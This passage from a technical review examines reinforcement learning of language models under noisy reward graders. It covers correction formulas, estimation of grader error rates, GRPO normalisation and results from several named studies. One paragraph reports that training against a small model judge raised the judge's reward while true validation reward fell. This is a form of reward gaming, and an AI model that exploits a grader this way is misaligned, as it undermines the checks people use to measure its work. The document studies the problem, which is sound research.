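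A KL penalty, which holds the model close to its starting version, weakens the case for training longer. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, with this penalty, a model trained on noisy rewards settles at a lower accuracy than one trained on correct rewards, no matter how long training lasts. The penalty limits how far the reward can move the model, and noise weakens only the reward. Rad and colleagues also find that a KL penalty keeps the model from reaching perfect accuracy. They set the penalty to zero in their experiments, as did Plesner and colleagues.

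The size of the loss also varies a lot between models. El Mansouri and colleagues flipped verdicts on mathematics answers at rates of 10% for false passes and 20% for false failures, so J was again 0.7. They trained with Dr. GRPO. The results below are final accuracies on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and on the harder MATH.

| Model and benchmark | Correct rewards | Noisy rewards | Noisy rewards with correction |
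|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9% | 39.7% | 43.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8% | 51.0% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2% | 39.5% | 45.2% |

The same error rates lowered one model's score by 1.8 points and another's by 12.8. Some of this difference is probably chance, since Llama-3.2-3B scored higher with 30% false passes and 40% false failures (52.6%) than with the milder noise in the table. A team therefore can't use someone else's experiment to determine how much cleaner verdicts would improve its own results.

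### Correcting the reward instead of rerunning the grader

The last column of that table comes from a method that needs no reruns during training. If a team knows the grader's error rates, it can adjust each reward so that the errors cancel on average. Cai and colleagues derive two versions of this adjustment.

Backward correction inverts the straight-line relation between truth and expected reward:

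corrected reward = (verdict − false-pass rate) / J

If a grader passes 10% of incorrect outputs and fails 20% of correct ones, then J = 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7. The corrected reward is (1 − 0.1)/0.7 = 1.29 for a pass and −0.1/0.7 = −0.14 for a failure. A correct output passes 80% of the time, so its average corrected reward is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1. An incorrect output averages 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0. These averages match the true rewards, but individual rewards are noisier. The standard deviation for a correct output rises from 0.40 to 0.57, and the increase is much larger when J is small.

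Forward correction weights the update directly and needs only the false-failure rate:

- A pass gets a weight equal to the false-failure rate, here +0.2.
- A failure gets that rate minus 1, here −0.8.

A correct output then has an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and an incorrect one has 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, which is −J. On average, training pushes the model away from incorrect outputs and leaves correct ones alone. The false-pass rate changes the size of this push but not its direction.

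A team usually can't estimate these rates from reruns alone, because reruns don't show which outputs are correct. It normally has to run the grader on outputs already known to be right or wrong.

In theory, three grading runs per output are enough to estimate the grader's two error rates without any labels. The shares of outputs with zero, one, two and three passes provide three independent figures, enough to solve for the two error rates and the share of correct outputs. But this works only if all correct outputs have the same pass probability and so do all incorrect ones. If a grader always repeated its verdicts, every output would have zero or three passes, and the method would estimate both error rates as zero even if some verdicts were wrong.

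Both papers get their rates from outside information instead. Cai and colleagues start with a rule-based checker for mathematics answers and assume that everything it accepts is correct. They send a random sample of its rejections to TinyV, a small language model trained as a verifier. Suppose that the checker accepts 200 answers, and that TinyV overturns five rejections in a 10% sample. That implies about 50 wrongly rejected answers in total, so the checker rejects an estimated 50 of 250 correct answers, or 20%. The system updates this estimate as the policy learns.

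El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the training questions, for which they have correct answers, and spoil half of the answers by changing numbers or adding bugs. On GSM8K this gives 747 correct and 747 incorrect answers. Counting only sampling error, the binomial formula puts the resulting estimate of J within about 0.045 of its true value for the noisier of their two mathematics reward models. However, a reward model may detect changed numbers more reliably than the trained model's own mistakes, which would make the measured false-pass rate too low.

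### Why the group's standard deviation cancels the correction

Backward correction doesn't change the advantages in ordinary GRPO, because it only shifts and rescales the rewards. GRPO removes the shift by subtracting the mean and the rescaling by dividing by the standard deviation. For example, with two passes in eight rollouts, the corrected rewards above have a mean of 0.214 and a standard deviation of 0.619. The passes get advantages of (1.29 − 0.214)/0.619 = +1.73 and the failures get −0.58, the same as with uncorrected rewards.

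Cai and colleagues therefore skip the division and scale the corrected values by a fixed or slowly changing number. For forward correction, even subtracting the group mean would cancel the effect, so by default they don't subtract it. These changes also avoid amplifying chance failures in solved groups. If one of eight correct rollouts fails by chance, it gets a weight of −0.8 and the others get +0.2, compared with −2.65 and +0.38 under GRPO.

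El Mansouri and colleagues change the divisor in their GRPO version. They compute the variance of the corrected rewards, subtract the variance expected from grading errors, and divide by the square root of what remains. This square root estimates the standard deviation that a perfect grader's rewards would have had. Their Dr. GRPO version doesn't divide by a standard deviation, so it doesn't need this correction.

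### What the correction results can show

When El Mansouri and colleagues used real reward models instead of artificial noise, correction raised accuracy in every Dr. GRPO comparison. The largest gain was on GSM8K, where correction raised Llama-3.2-1B from 52.5% to 59.2% with the strict reward model mentioned earlier, which rejects 39% of correct mathematics answers. On programming problems, correction added 1.5 and 0.1 points with a reward model that had 53% false passes and 23% false failures.

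It is unclear whether removing bias caused these gains. The experiments used one pair of error rates for all questions, so under Dr. GRPO the corrected advantage is the ordinary advantage divided by J. Every advantage grows by the same factor, 1.7 for the reward model in the Llama example and 4.2 for the programming one. This is equivalent to increasing the reward relative to the KL penalty. An uncorrected run with a smaller KL penalty and a learning rate adjusted to match might do just as well.

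Chance may also account for part of the gains. El Mansouri and colleagues trained one GRPO model with no correction and another with corrected rewards but the usual divisor. These two setups should produce identical advantages, but the first model reached 76.5% and the second 72.8%. A model trained with the full correction, which also adjusts the divisor, reached 79.1%. Its 2.6-point lead over the uncorrected model is smaller than the 3.7-point gap between the two models that should have matched.

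Cai and colleagues averaged their results over five random seeds and six mathematics benchmarks. In the table, "appeals" means that TinyV rechecked rejected answers and could overturn the rejections. For the last row, they used the appeals to estimate the false-failure rate and then applied forward correction.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
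|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.3% | 45.2% | 12.6% | 25.2% |
| Rule-based checker | 31.6% | 50.8% | 15.9% | 41.1% |
| Model judge | 27.0% | 49.6% | 8.7% | 29.6% |
| Checker with appeals | 30.1% | 51.2% | 14.1% | 39.3% |
| Forward correction | 33.7% | 53.2% | 17.3% | 43.1% |

Forward correction scored highest for all four models, beating the next-best reward by 1.4 points for Llama and by 2.0 to 2.1 points for the other three. But those runs also dropped the group mean and standard deviation, so the correction was not the only difference between them and the other runs.

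Forward correction is also less sensitive to errors in the estimated rates. When Cai and colleagues deliberately used wrong rates, forward correction's results hardly changed, while backward correction's got worse as the assumed error rates rose. In the running example, overestimating both rates by 10 percentage points reduces backward correction's divisor from 0.7 to 0.5, which widens the gap between a corrected pass and a corrected failure by 40%.

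A reward correction that uses one pair of error rates treats all passing outputs alike, so it can't identify which ones passed by mistake. Rerunning the grader can reveal these mistakes if they are random.

### Errors that repeat whenever the grader runs

Cai and colleagues also tested errors that regrading could not change. They used the task and the text of the answer to determine whether to flip each verdict, so the same answer to the same question always got the same verdict. Incorrect answers passed 20% of the time. Correct answers failed 5% of the time in standard formats and 45% of the time in risky ones, such as decimals or answers without the expected box.

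Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.3% before training and 17.6% after training on these rewards without correction. With backward correction it scored 31.2%, and with forward correction 31.9%.

The large gain from backward correction suggests that dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation did much of the damage in ordinary GRPO. The gain probably has little to do with estimating the true reward, because with fixed error rates the correction multiplies every advantage by the same number, as in the Dr. GRPO case. The main remaining difference from ordinary GRPO is that backward correction leaves out the division.

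Repeated errors also tend to affect several rollouts in a group. Plesner and colleagues mention a checker that compares text and would reject 1/e² − 1/6 when the stored answer is (6 − e²)/(6e²), although the two are equal. If all eight rollouts write the first form, all eight fail and get the same reward. If only four do, the model learns to avoid a correct way of writing the answer.

Shared errors make a group of rollouts less informative about the grader than its size suggests. With an error correlation of 0.5, the formula for effective runs makes eight rollouts worth about 1.8 independent ones. But a correlation measured across many tasks can come partly from differences in difficulty. If a grader never errs on half the tasks and errs independently on 20% of the outputs for the other half, its errors on two rollouts for the same task have a correlation of 0.11, although neither error influences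 the other. Removing this effect requires comparing tasks with similar error rates. Rerunning a deterministic checker removes neither this effect nor the rest of the correlation.

Training with a model judge can give worse results than training with the artificial noise. Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a judge that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, validation reward peaked at 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge from the same family, it peaked at 0.704 early in training and then fell to 0.652, while the reward given by the judge kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct programs, but the programs accepted by the smaller judge were less often correct.

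Training with the model judge of Cai and colleagues lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy from 12.6% to 8.7%. Each judge had only one training run and graded a different model's outputs, so comparing the judges can't show which kind of error caused the decline. The judges ran at temperature zero, so reruns would probably have repeated most of their errors. A team that sees accuracy fall below its starting point should check the judge against known answers before trying reruns.

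### Combining verdicts during training

Of these experiments, the appeals in the study by Cai and colleagues come closest to testing a combining rule. An answer is rewarded if either the checker or TinyV accepts it, so this is best-of-2 with two different graders. Compared with the checker alone, average accuracy fell by 1.5 to 1.8 points on three models and rose by 0.4 on the fourth, even though this rule should suit a rule-based checker, whose main weakness is rejecting correct answers.

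TinyV's false passes are a likely cause, because best-of-k keeps every false pass from any grader. The same appeals were more useful for estimating an error rate than for changing individual rewards, although the forward-corrected runs had the other differences described above. The result does not directly apply to retrying a flaky test suite, where the second run has the same standards as the first.

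None of these four studies runs one grader several times per output and compares different values of k. The closest is the recommendation study described earlier, which replaced one Reddit user's reply with the average over all replies. But those replies came from people with different tastes, not from repeated runs of one grader. The effect of k on a trained model is therefore still predicted from error rates rather than measured.

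A direct test would compare training the same model with one verdict per rollout and with a majority of three, keeping everything else fixed. For fairness, it would also include a run that uses the extra grading compute for more rollouts instead. Detecting a small effect would take many runs. In the experiments of Plesner and colleagues, late validation reward had a standard deviation of 1.4 points across clean runs, and each run took about 64 GPU-hours. By the usual sample-size formula, an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference takes about 31 runs per setting, or roughly 4,000 GPU-hours for two settings. A three-point difference takes only four or five runs per setting. A noisy model judge would be a sensible starting point, since a three-point difference is plausible there.

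### Whether noise can help

Some noisy runs scored higher than clean ones. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, programs written by Qwen3 8B passed all three tests on the first attempt at a peak rate of 84.1% after training with 10% whole-group noise, compared with 81.4% for clean training. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the run with 5% noise peaked at 60.4%, the run with 30% noise at 60.3%, and the clean run at 60.0%. In El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.2-1B trained with noisy but corrected rewards beat the clean run by more than five points.

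Noise could in principle help a model escape a mediocre solution. Plesner and colleagues illustrate this with the two-dimensional Ackley function, a standard test problem with many local minima. The search stayed near its starting point without noise, but some searches with noise moved toward the best solution. However, they added this noise to a numeric reward in a toy problem, and they do not claim that the same effect explains their language-model results. The programming result comes from two runs per setting and the science result from one, and both use the best scores reached during training.

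Heavier noise had a clearer effect, making the model less reliable without reducing how many problems it could solve. With 40% whole-group noise, first-attempt success on the programming problems fell to 75.6%, but the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts stayed at 89.4%, the same as with clean rewards.
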